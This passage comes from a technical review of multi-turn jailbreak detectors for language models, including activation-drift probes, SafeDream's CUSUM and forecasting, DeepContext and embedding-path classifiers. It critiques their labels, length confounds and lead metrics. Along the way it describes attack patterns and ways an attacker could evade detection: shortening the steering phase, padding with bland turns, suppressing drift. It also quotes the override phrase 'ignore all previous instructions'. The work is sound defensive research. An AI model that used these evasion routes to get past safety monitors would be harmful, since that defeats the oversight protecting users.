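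Kulkarni concludes that the three-phase labels are essential, but the experiment removes the pivoting category and stops labelling individual turns at the same time. A detector trained on turn-by-turn labels with only two categories, benign and adversarial, would show whether the pivoting category itself helps. *NeuroFilter* used conversation-level labels and had few false alarms in some of its tests, so such labels don't always fail this badly.

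The probes also don't transfer between models. A probe that takes whole activations can't run on a model whose activations have a different number of entries, such as 5,120 for Qwen and 5,376 for Gemma. Probes that use only the five features can run on any model, but they averaged an F1 of 50% on models they were not trained on. One likely reason is that the scale of drift differs between models, so a drift of 9 may be large in one and negligible in another. Dividing each model's drift by its typical drift in harmless conversations might help.

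Kulkarni also simulated an attacker who suppresses drift, and detection kept working until most of the drift was gone. However, the simulation altered stored activations directly, whereas a real attacker can influence them only through the words they choose.

### What the LMSYS labels mark

The low detection rate on LMSYS is partly due to how the data was labeled. Zheng and colleagues ran each message separately through OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for harmful content, and Kulkarni treats every flagged turn as adversarial. The filter passes every message of a covert attack, so the conversation is labeled harmless. If a detector correctly flags it, the result counts as a false positive.

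Zheng and colleagues report that, of the 54,427 conversations the filter flagged in the full dataset, 62% contain sexual content and 39% contain harassment. They also warn that the filter may miss a lot of harmful material. The other categories are violence, hate and self-harm, and none of the five is specific to advice on fraud or hacking, which are typical goals of a jailbreak. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, only a later version of the filter returns an "illicit" category.

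In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) compared the moderation flags on 777,453 English LMSYS conversations with a list of hostile and coercive phrases, and found that the flags mostly mark requests for toxic content. Typical jailbreak wording, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, contains nothing toxic, so moderation tends to miss it.

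Zeng and colleagues also found that the filter flags 4.03% of first messages, compared with 3.25% of later ones. All five of Kulkarni's features have fixed values at the first turn, so they can't distinguish one conversation from another. Only the activation itself can reveal an explicit request in the opening message.

The detection rate of 47% to 71% on LMSYS therefore measures how well the probes reproduce a message-level filter, and the false positives may include real attacks. In the LMSYS test data, the probes for all four models missed the same 32 of the 166 conversations labelled adversarial. Kulkarni suggests that these are attack patterns missing from the training data, but some may not be attacks at all. People could check the labels with little effort by reading those 32 conversations and the five labelled harmless that all four probes flagged.

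### How early the alarm comes

Kulkarni measured alarm timing only on the synthetic data, because only those data have labels for pivoting turns. An alarm counts as early if it comes before the first adversarial turn. The original test attacks average 1.9 pivoting turns, and Kulkarni then generated 329 more conversations that average 6.7.

| Model | Early alarms, original | Mean lead, original | Early alarms, extended | Mean lead, extended |
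|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +0.18 turns | 66% | +1.25 turns |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 26% | +0.31 turns | 77% | +1.50 turns |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 26% | +0.22 turns | 80% | +1.64 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | +0.13 turns | 83% | +1.56 turns |

In the original data, about three quarters of the attacks triggered no early alarm. The results look much better for the extended conversations, but only because Kulkarni told the language model that wrote them to include a steering phase of at least four to six turns and to write 14 to 20 turns in total. A real attacker chooses how long the steering phase lasts, and one who knows about the detector can shorten it.

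Extra pivoting turns also give the detector more chances to raise an alarm early. Suppose each pivoting turn independently has a 14% chance of triggering one. With 1.9 such turns, the chance of an early alarm is 1 − 0.86^1.9, or about 25%. With 6.7 turns, it is about 64%. This rough calculation nearly matches the result for Gemma, so the detector may not have become any better at recognising a pivoting turn in that model. Early detection improved by more than this on the other three models, so the extra turns alone don't explain their results.

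Conversation length is another possible explanation. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at turn 7 whatever the user writes. If the first adversarial turn is turn 6, the lead is −1. If a longer steering phase moves that turn to 9, the lead becomes +2, even though the alarm still comes at turn 7. Counting the detector's false alarms on harmless conversations of 14 to 20 turns could rule this out.

Early detection also depends on the type of attack. On Llama, 44% of gradual escalations in the original data triggered an early alarm, with a mean lead of 0.7 turns. For attacks that misuse the model's tools, the figure was 15%, with a mean lead of −0.3 turns. Kulkarni explains that individual tool requests resemble legitimate ones.

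Small leads also depend on where the labels change. In one published example, the first message labelled adversarial is the assistant's refusal, which comes just before the user's first openly adversarial message. The numbering in these examples counts user messages and replies separately, so six pivoting "turns" can mean three user messages and three replies. If the leads are counted the same way, 1.6 turns is less than one full exchange. Either way, an average lead of 0.13 to 0.31 turns is too small to mean much when language models disagree about which turns are pivoting.

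None of these leads can be converted into a lead over the compliance point, because the probed models never had to answer the requests.

### Distance or number of turns

Cumulative drift never decreases, so long conversations tend to have high values whatever they are about. Suppose harmless conversations move 2 units on each turn after the first, attacks move 3, and the alarm threshold is 20. Attacks then pass the threshold at turn 8 and harmless conversations at turn 12. If the harmless test conversations all end by turn 11, the detector raises no false alarms in testing, but in use it would flag every harmless conversation that reaches turn 12.

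In the synthetic training set, a late turn is much more likely to be adversarial than an early one, because adversarial turns come near the end of attacks and attacks outnumber harmless conversations by more than three to one. A classifier can therefore predict the label partly by counting turns, and an analysis of Gemma shows that the trees did so. Kulkarni replaced the activation with 65,536 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as many features that are mostly zero, and gave the trees the turn number as a sixth trajectory feature. The turn number received 4.6% of the total importance, more than any other single feature. All six trajectory features together received 6.1%.

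Kulkarni then removed the turn number from the final detector and found that detection improved. This control is useful but incomplete, because the remaining features still determine the turn number. Cumulative drift divided by mean drift is t − 1. In the worked example, 9 / 4.5 = 2, so the conversation is at turn 3. Decision trees can't divide one feature by another directly, but they can approximate the result with enough splits on both.

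An experiment with text embeddings shows how easily path length can replace a turn count. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) trained classifiers to tell successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones. The failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. AUROC stayed at 0.991 when the number of turns was removed from the features, because path length replaced it. When Ozmen and Majumdar trimmed the conversations to the same six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

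That experiment shows that removing the turn number is not enough to control for length. Kulkarni's results might not fall as far, because the experiment used embeddings of separate messages instead of activations, compared two groups of attacks instead of comparing attacks with harmless conversations, and was designed with an extreme difference in length. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, so readers can see how much the results depend on length.

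Mean drift is a better control than removing the turn number, since it measures distance per turn and doesn't automatically grow with each turn. But the detector uses it alongside cumulative drift. Training the detector without cumulative drift would show how well it works with only features that don't accumulate.

The best evidence against a simple turn counter comes from splitting the LMSYS test conversations by length. The ranges cover the four models.

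| Length | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 53–58% | 4.6–5.7% |
| 11 to 20 turns | 55–66% | 3.9–6.1% |
| 21 turns or more | 31–42% | 0–2.9% |

These probes flagged long harmless conversations least often, the opposite of what a turn counter would do. They also missed more attacks in long conversations, which Kulkarni attributes to the drift that builds up in any long chat. The trees may still be using length, though, if they learned from the LMSYS training data that very long conversations are usually harmless. These conversations also have the least reliable labels.

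The synthetic conversations, which produced the rise from 76.2% to 93.8%, would need the same split. The probes trained on all three sources flagged only 0.5% to 2% of the harmless conversations in that set. If those are about as long as the attacks, the probes can't be relying on turn count alone. Someone would still have to repeat the comparison with conversations cut to equal lengths to find out how much of the 17.6-point gain comes from length.

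Distance on its own is also a poor detector. Kulkarni tested a plain threshold on cumulative drift, without the trees or activations. It caught 99% to 100% of attacks in the mixed test set but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations, because many of those drift far too. The full detector's low false positive rates depend on what the trees learn from the activations and the other features.

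## SafeDream: adding up weak warnings and forecasting the next turns

Yan, Lin and colleagues released SafeDream in April 2026. Like Kulkarni's detector, it keeps a running total, but of risk estimates instead of distances. A turn that looks safe lowers the total. When the total is inconclusive, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue.

### From an activation to a risk score

SafeDream runs alongside Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, without changing its weights. At each turn, SafeDream takes the layer-19 activation after the model has processed the conversation up to and including the new user message, but before the reply begins. This activation, h, has 3,584 entries.

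The linear part of the detector projects h onto five directions:

s_k = d_k·h, for k = 1, …, 5

An algorithm called refusal direction optimization finds these directions by searching for shifts in the activation that make the model refuse or comply. Yan and colleagues ran it on harmful and harmless prompts and chose layer 19 because shifts there had the strongest effect on refusal. The projections resemble five linear probes, except that their weights are chosen for their effect on the model's behaviour rather than for how well they separate labelled examples. These weights stay fixed while the rest of SafeDream trains.

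The five projections leave out most of what the activation h contains, so a small attention network splits h into chunks and uses the projections to weight each chunk. It outputs 64 more numbers, for a total of 69. This step is non-linear because the weights depend on the activation.

A final classifier turns the 69 numbers into a risk score r between 0 and 1. To produce its training labels, three automatic judges (HarmBench's classifier, GPT-4o and MD-Judge) each mark the model's reply as harmful (1) or not (0). The label for a turn is the average of the three, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In effect, r estimates this average before the model writes its reply.

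### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

SafeDream uses CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) to decide when to raise an alarm, rather than raising one whenever r passes 0.5. The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for industrial quality control. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts it with Shewhart's older control chart, which looks only at the current measurement and can be very slow to detect small changes. A probe with no memory of earlier turns has the same weakness.

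CUSUM works here with the log-odds of the risk score, Λ = log(r / (1 − r)), which is 0 when r is 0.5 and negative when r is lower. SafeDream keeps r slightly away from 0 and 1 so that no single turn can contribute an unlimited amount. The running total starts at 0 and changes at each turn:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

The tolerance κ sets how risky a turn must look before it adds to the total, G. SafeDream raises an alarm when G reaches a set level. The table shows an invented conversation with κ = −2 and an alarm level of 2.

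| Turn | Risk score r | Λ | Λ − κ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 (alarm) |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes at turn 3, although no score so far has exceeded 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 on the single-turn score would not have triggered the alarm until turn 4.

The extra turn comes with a risk of false alarms. With κ = −2, every turn with a risk score above about 0.12 raises the total. A harmless conversation that stays at 0.2 adds 0.6 per turn and triggers the alarm at turn 4, so CUSUM can also end up measuring how long a conversation is. If the scores stay below 0.12, the total remains at 0 however long the conversation lasts. Attackers could lower the total by inserting bland messages, since one turn with a risk score of 0.02 would take 1.9 off it.

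### What the optimality theorem covers

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states a guarantee for CUSUM when the distributions before and after the change are both known. Among all rules with at least a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay in detecting the change. For this guarantee to hold, CUSUM must add up log-likelihood ratios, where each ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is after the change than before it. The exact result that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe also assumes independent observations.

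SafeDream adds up log-odds from a learned classifier. By Bayes' rule, if r were an accurate probability and a share π of the training turns were harmful,

Λ = log-likelihood ratio + log(π / (1 − π))

Setting κ to the last term would leave exactly the ratio the theorem needs. For κ = −2, π would be about 12%.

r is only an estimate, and its errors can accumulate. Neighbouring activations reflect much of the same history, so one misleading passage may raise the score at several turns and be counted as new evidence each time. An attack that escalates gradually also has no single turn where one fixed distribution replaces another.

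Even exact likelihood ratios would give a weak guarantee in short conversations. An alarm level of 2 guarantees an average of only e², or about 7.4, harmless turns between false alarms. Guaranteeing an average of 1,000 turns requires a level of about 6.9. To reach that level within three turns, the average turn would have to be about ten times as probable in an attack as in a harmless conversation.

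The alarm level therefore has to come from data, which is common for CUSUM on language-model signals. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM within single prompts, to the model's uncertainty about each token, and tunes the level on training data. A negative tolerance falls outside the classical theory but improved F1 on all six models tested. CUSUM can thus be useful without the theorem. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that when Page developed it, he wanted a scheme that was easy to use and worked well, and was not trying to prove it optimal.

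### Simulating the next three turns

When the evidence is ambiguous, SafeDream runs a forecast using a small four-layer transformer. This network predicts the next 69-number state from the earlier states and compact encodings of the user's messages. The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a random user message from the training attacks, predict the state that would follow, and repeat for three turns. Do this eight times.
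2. Do the same with messages from harmless training conversations.
3. Score the predicted states and continue the running total G along each simulated path.
4. Raise an alarm if the attack continuations look sufficiently riskier than the harmless ones.

SafeDream generates no text during the forecast, which adds less than 100 milliseconds. An ordinary turn takes less than 5.

The forecast estimates what would happen if the user attacked, not whether the user will attack. A nurse's questions about overdoses might bring the model close to a dangerous answer even if the nurse never intends to ask for one. The harmless continuations are meant to correct for this, but training itself creates some of the contrast, because it penalizes the classifier whenever the gap between the two kinds of continuation is below 0.3.

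The simulated attacks are also crude. SafeDream draws each message independently, so consecutive questions can come from different attacks on different subjects. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers plan their messages as a sequence, so the forecast could underestimate the risk.

### Three sets of attacks and their harmless counterparts

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three datasets. XGuard-Train, from *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), contains about 30,000 attacks written by cooperating language models. These attacks cover 13 risk categories and average 5.1 turns. SafeDialBench has 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English. SafeMTData, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), has 1,680 dialogues that approach a harmful goal through people or things connected with it, such as a known bomb-maker.

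For each attack, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the topic of the attack's first user message, with a similar number of turns. If any of the three judges flagged a turn, GPT-4o rewrote the conversation.

Matching the length prevents a detector from identifying attacks by the number of turns. In CoSafe, another collection of multi-turn attacks, every risky session has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that a detector can therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 on CoSafe just by counting turns.

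Subject and style can still distinguish the two groups, although Yan and colleagues claim that, with topics matched as well, only the way the conversation develops can. Multi-turn attacks tend to open innocently, so conversations with matched first messages may later cover very different subjects. An attack that begins with a museum exhibit on chemical warfare may end with a recipe for a chemical weapon, while its harmless counterpart may keep discussing the exhibit. GPT-4o wrote all the harmless conversations, whereas people wrote the user messages in SafeDialBench's attacks, so style also differs in that collection. Discarding conversations that the judges flag also removes some of the harmless cases most likely to cause false alarms.

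One test suggests that these differences don't explain everything. On XGuard-Train, a network that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance, while the transformer reached 0.908. Shuffling the turns reduced the transformer's AUROC to 0.633, so it appears to use their order. But a version of SafeDream that Yan and colleagues describe as reduced to single-turn classification caught 83.0% of attacks and flagged 9.8% of harmless conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result for the network that processed each turn separately.

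### Detection, false alarms and lead

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with eight other systems. Five are guard models, which are language models that check messages or replies for harm. They assess each turn independently. The other three change the chat model's weights: circuit breakers, X-Boundary and TARS, which trains the model to reason about safety before it answers. Each cell below gives the mean lead in turns, the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless conversations flagged.

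| System | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | +1.11 / 88.7% / 7.9% | +1.20 / 91.8% / 6.6% | +1.06 / 89.7% / 8.0% |
| TARS | +0.38 / 85.4% / 5.9% | +0.55 / 81.9% / 5.7% | +0.31 / 81.4% / 4.2% |
| X-Boundary | +0.33 / 87.9% / 7.0% | +0.37 / 83.0% / 9.4% | +0.28 / 81.3% / 9.1% |
| Circuit breakers | +0.25 / 84.5% / 9.4% | +0.42 / 80.2% / 7.1% | +0.23 / 79.7% / 8.4% |
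| SelfDefend (guard model) | −0.07 / 63.8% / 22.0% | −0.18 / 68.2% / 11.5% | −0.35 / 59.1% / 23.8% |
| WildGuard (guard model) | −0.53 / 72.6% / 22.4% | −0.89 / 55.4% / 17.7% | −0.68 / 54.6% / 19.4% |

In all three collections, SafeDream has the longest lead and catches the most attacks, but TARS flags fewer harmless conversations, about half as many on SafeMTData. A false positive rate of 7.9% is high for a system whose alarm makes the model refuse. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

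All five guard models have negative mean leads in all three collections, but the test setup favours SafeDream. Yan and colleagues trained it on conversations from the same collections and used the judges' labels both for training and for setting the compliance point. The guard models ran with their default thresholds and received no such training. They also judged each turn separately, although a guard model can read the whole conversation. The tests included no other external detector with a memory, so they don't show whether SafeDream beats NeuroFilter or a simple running average of probe scores.

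Some of the guard-model figures are also inconsistent. On XGuard-Train, GuardReasoner caught 61.9% of attacks and flagged 14.7% of harmless conversations. With one harmless conversation per attack, its F1 should be about 0.70, but the published value is 0.597. SafeDream's figures are more consistent, with a calculated F1 of about 0.90 and a published F1 of 0.891.

All the results come from one chat model with 7 billion parameters. The refusal directions are specific to that model, so an operator would have to find new ones and retrain SafeDream for any other model.

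### Accumulation against forecasting

Yan and colleagues removed SafeDream's components one at a time and repeated the XGuard-Train test.

| Version | Mean lead | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | +1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | +1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without forecasting | +0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Forecasting attacks only | +1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |
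| Without the five refusal directions | +0.33 | 78.8% | 15.5% |

Removing CUSUM raises alarms 0.38 turns earlier and catches more attacks, but nearly doubles the false positive rate. In the worked example, CUSUM raised the alarm one turn earlier than a single-turn threshold of 0.5, but a lower threshold would have raised it just as early. The ablation doesn't compare the two versions at the same false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether accumulation is worthwhile.

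Forecasting accounts for about half of the lead. Without it, SafeDream still warns slightly earlier than TARS but catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. SafeDream also needs the harmless continuations, because its false positive rate more than triples when it forecasts only attacks.

The false positive rate also rises when forecasting is removed altogether, from 7.9% to 10.2%. Forecasting gives SafeDream an additional way to raise an alarm, so removing it can't create false alarms if everything else stays the same. The thresholds or the classifier must have changed too, perhaps because the classifier was no longer trained on simulated states. The drop in lead may be partly due to those changes.

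Removing the five refusal directions lowered F1 the most, from 0.891 to 0.740. Using fewer than five directions also reduced performance. This is good evidence that the linear part of the detector helps, although the attention network depends on the same projections, so removing them may have impaired that network too.

### Whose compliance the judges scored

The three judges see only the text of each reply, without the rest of the conversation, so they may miss harm that comes from combining several replies, as in a mosaic attack. If they do, they mark the compliance point too late, which makes the lead look longer than it is.

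The judges also differ in timing. Requiring one vote instead of two shortens SafeDream's mean lead by 2.64 turns, so the first judge flags a conversation that much earlier, on average, than the second. In conversations of about five turns, this gap is larger than any difference between the detectors.

It is also unclear which model's replies the judges scored. Rahman and colleagues replaced the harmful replies in XGuard-Train's successful jailbreaks with refusals, because they built the collection for safety training. Ren and colleagues likewise inserted refusals where harm first appeared. The published dialogues therefore lack the harmful replies needed to locate a compliance point, and Yan and colleagues don't explain where they got others.

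Yan and colleagues may have had Qwen2.5-7B answer the user's messages again. But the attackers wrote those messages in response to different replies, so the conversations may no longer make sense, and Qwen may never comply in some of them. SafeDialBench includes the original replies, which Cao and colleagues obtained from GPT-4, Doubao and ChatGLM. If Yan and colleagues used those, the lead on SafeDialBench is the gap between a warning based on Qwen's activations and the point where a different model complied.

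### The share of attacks caught in time

Two detectors with the same mean lead can prevent different numbers of harmful replies. Suppose one detector flags ten attacks exactly one turn early, while another flags five of them four turns early and the other five two turns late. Both have a mean lead of one turn, but the first prevents all ten harmful replies and the second prevents only five.

Yan and colleagues don't report the share of attacks that SafeDream flags before or at the compliance point. That share can't be higher than the share it flags at all, so at least 11.3% of the XGuard-Train attacks got through without a timely alarm. The true figure may be much higher.

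The closest published measure is the early warning rate, the share of attacks in which SafeDream raises an alarm earlier than a given competitor. Against TARS on XGuard-Train, the rate is 93.9%, but SafeDream caught only 88.7% of those attacks. Since it can't be earlier on an attack it never flags, the rate must leave out some attacks, probably the ones SafeDream missed. The rate also doesn't measure whether the alarm comes before the compliance point, so an alarm three turns after that point counts as a success if the competitor's comes four turns after.

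Missed attacks create a similar problem for the mean lead:

mean lead = (1/N) · Σ (c_i − t_i)

Here N is the number of attacks, c_i is the compliance point and t_i is the turn of the alarm. A missed attack has no t_i, and the formula doesn't specify a substitute. If each missed attack counts as a lead of 0, SafeDream's mean lead on the XGuard-Train attacks it caught is 1.11 / 0.887, or about 1.25 turns. If missed attacks count as alarms after the last turn, every miss lowers the mean. In that case, the guard models' negative leads may come largely from the many attacks they missed rather than from late alarms on the ones they caught.

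The lead is even harder to interpret for the systems that change the model's weights, because they don't raise alarms. Yan and colleagues give each modified model the conversation up to turn t and count a refusal as an alarm. Suppose the original model complies at turn 4. A modified model that answers three harmless questions and refuses the fourth has prevented all the harm without refusing anything harmless, yet its lead is 0. To get a lead of +1, it would have to refuse a question that the original model answered harmlessly. TARS's shorter lead therefore doesn't show that it stops fewer attacks in time.

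## DeepContext and embedding geometry: tracking a conversation from its text alone

Yan and colleagues compared SafeDream with guard models that judged each turn separately. SafeDream had two advantages over them, access to the chat model's activations and a memory of earlier turns. A detector can keep such a memory without the activations, using only the text of the conversation.

### DeepContext's stored state

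Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), from the vendor Highflame, built such a detector and describe it in *DeepContext*. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, converts each user message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the message. BERT reads each message alone, so a bland follow-up has the same embedding whatever came before it.

A recurrent network supplies the context. It stores a state h, with 2,048 numbers in each of three layers, and updates it after every message:

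h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t−1) + z_t · h̃_t

Here h̃_t is a proposed new state, which the network computes from the message's embedding and the old state. The gate z_t sets how much of each stored number to replace. Suppose one stored number is 0.6 and the proposed value is 0.1. With a gate of 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is close to the old value. With a gate of 0.9, it drops to 0.15. TrajGuard always replaces 20% of its running score, whereas DeepContext computes a new gate for each message, so it can learn to retain signs of an attack through several turns of small talk.

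A final classifier takes both the state and the current embedding, so it can flag an openly harmful message even if the earlier ones were innocent. The detector is non-linear throughout. As described, it encodes only the user's messages, so it can't detect whether the model refused or complied.

DeepContext's training data contain 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. The test set has 210 multi-turn jailbreaks from six sources and 800 harmless conversations from four others. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report false positive rates, so the rates in the third column are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall.

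| System | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 | Mean turn of alarm | Delay per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 0.84 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 0.67 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 0.67 | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 3.4% | 0.65 | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 0.51 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
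| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 1.8% | 0.19 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

DeepContext detects far more attacks than Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano at nearly the same false positive rate, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain its higher F1. It also needs only 2 GB of graphics memory, and its delay is only 19 milliseconds even on an older, smaller graphics card.

The average turn at which DeepContext raises an alarm doesn't show how much warning it gives, because Albrethsen and colleagues did not measure when the model complied. The average can also include only the attacks that a system caught. Qwen3Guard has the earliest average alarm, probably because it mostly catches attacks that are obvious from the start.

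### Memory or training data

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the result to the stored state and call it a victory of "state over scale", but their experiments don't isolate the state's effect. They did not test DeepContext without its recurrent network, and the other systems were not trained on Highflame's data, which include different samples from some of the test sources.

Two of their results suggest that training matters too. On JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts where memory can't help, DeepContext had an F1 of 0.98 and the next best system, Qwen3Guard, had 0.88. The second result suggests that conversation history is of little use to a classifier that hasn't learned what to look for in it. When the researchers gave four language-model guardrails the whole conversation instead of its last five turns, none improved, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

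Conversation length may also have helped DeepContext. The attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four. A recurrent network can easily learn to count turns, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report results for conversations of equal length.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests memory more cleanly, using a detector called JDPI. The researchers ran it on each user message alone and separately on all the user's messages so far, and flagged a conversation if any turn triggered an alarm. Including the history reduced the false positive rate from 51% to 22% and the share of missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages imply only 82 harmless conversations and 142 attacks, but the drop in false alarms, from 42 to 18, is too large to dismiss as noise.

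### The shape of a path through message embeddings

Ozmen and Majumdar's *PsychoPass* measures the shape of the path that the messages' text embeddings trace, rather than training a network to retain what the user wrote. Most of its near-perfect accuracy came from conversation length, but a weaker signal remained when the conversations compared were equally long. The study also tests how early that signal appears.

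Ozmen and Majumdar represented each user message and each reply as a separate vector of up to 4,096 numbers, using two methods. One was TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the message and falls with its frequency across messages. The other was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large embedding model.

For each path, they computed the length, the straight-line distance from start to end, the directness (distance divided by length), the average step and several similar quantities. In the earlier example, with length 9 and distance 3, directness is 0.33. They also included measures of timing, such as the longest run of messages over which a coordinate never rises. A logistic regression or a set of decision trees then classified the conversation. The regression is linear in these features, which are nonlinear functions of the embeddings.

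The data are 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, with success rates from 48% for GPT-OSS 120B to 81% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifiers had to predict which attacks would succeed. To equalize length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. They then removed more turns from the end.

| Turns visible | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
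|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

These figures are for TF-IDF with logistic regression. The signal is weak but appears early. Every successful attack in this pool lasted at least six turns, so an alarm at turn 2 would come at least four turns before the harmful reply. Llama Guard is a poor comparison because it is designed to recognise harmful content. Every conversation here is an attack, so there is no reason to expect it to score the failed ones lower.

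The pool also leaves out most of the attacks a guardrail needs to stop. The published totals imply that only about 640 of some 5,240 successful attacks (12%) lasted long enough to be included, so the early signal comes from the slowest ones.

The study contains no harmless conversations, so we can't calculate a false positive rate for ordinary users, but we can calculate how often the classifier flagged attacks that later failed. With six turns visible, it caught 72% of the successful attacks and flagged about 43% of the failed ones. With two turns visible, it caught 59% of the successful attacks and flagged about 38% of the failed ones. Flagging a failed attack is hardly an error for a guardrail, but these rates show how much the two groups overlap.

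Ozmen and Majumdar also estimate how much of the original, near-perfect result came from length. They assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve, so that

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. The estimate is rough because the two AUROC values come from different sets of conversations.

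The paper offers a theorem to explain why two turns are enough, but it guarantees almost nothing at this separation. The theorem bounds the error rate by exp(−d² / 8), which is 0.93 for d = 0.74, while a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require a d of about 4.9.

The choice of embedding made little difference to accuracy, which Ozmen and Majumdar take as a sign that the geometry comes from the conversations rather than the encoder. However, the important features differed between the two encoders, and no family of features was reliably important in all four combinations of encoder and classifier. With TF-IDF, one of the most useful features was the longest run without a rise, which they interpret as the target model gradually conceding. But a TF-IDF coordinate is the weight of one word, and it also doesn't rise while that word is absent, so the feature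 may simply measure how long certain words stay out of the conversation.

### Attention across a finished conversation

Text classifiers can do much better than this when they are trained on harmless conversations as well as attacks. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), from the security company Zscaler, encoded each message separately and used a small transformer to compare the messages. After training on 98,626 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks in a test set of 14,038 conversations and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they tested, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

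Hu and colleagues also replaced the small transformer with a linear classifier on the average of the message embeddings. This version caught 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. Both versions use the same kind of encoder, so the comparison is good evidence that a detector's performance depends on how it combines turns, even when it has access to all of them.

The test data is closer to the training data than Hu and colleagues' description of it as out-of-distribution suggests. They removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing user message with the training set, but many of the harmless conversations in both sets come from the same four collections, and the attack strategies largely overlap. The detector also scores each conversation only once, up to the last user message. Hu and colleagues define early detection formally but report no results for it.

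### What activations could add

An outside company can run a text tracker on conversations with a closed model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TrajGuard works only on open-weight models because it needs activations, though the developer of a closed model can still probe it internally. A text tracker can also still run after a change of model. Kulkarni's probes stop working when the activations change size, but DeepContext's input is still the text of the conversation. DeepContext's accuracy could still drop if attackers adjust their messages to the new model.

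The model computes its activations from the text and any hidden instructions, so they can't contain information about the conversation that is absent from the text. Their possible advantage is that the model has already interpreted the text. If a user sets up a code in turn 1 and uses it in turn 6, a chat model has to decode the message to answer it, but a small encoder that reads only turn 6 lacks the information to do so. This advantage is far from certain in practice, since ciphers were among TrajGuard's weakest cases. Activation probes also have a low running cost, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

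Some studies do set activations beside text, but none of these comparisons settles the question for conversations:

- In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier on activations caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%, with 3.7% and 3.0% of harmless inputs flagged. For plainly harmful requests, Llama Guard led by 97.4% to 64.7%. The two had different training data.
- McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on their own synthetic dataset, and it did significantly worse than their attention probe. Word frequencies are a weak opponent. Adding a text classifier's score to a probe's often beat either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.
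- *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. But the text classifier read only the prompt, so the later gap may come from the reasoning text and not from anything special about activations.
- *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) compared sentence embeddings with activations for detecting hallucinated answers. The embeddings were uninformative, while the activations worked on short and medium passages. Above 1,000 tokens, the activations' AUROC was only 0.56, or 0.61 with an adaptation for long inputs. A long conversation could weaken a last-token probe in the same way.

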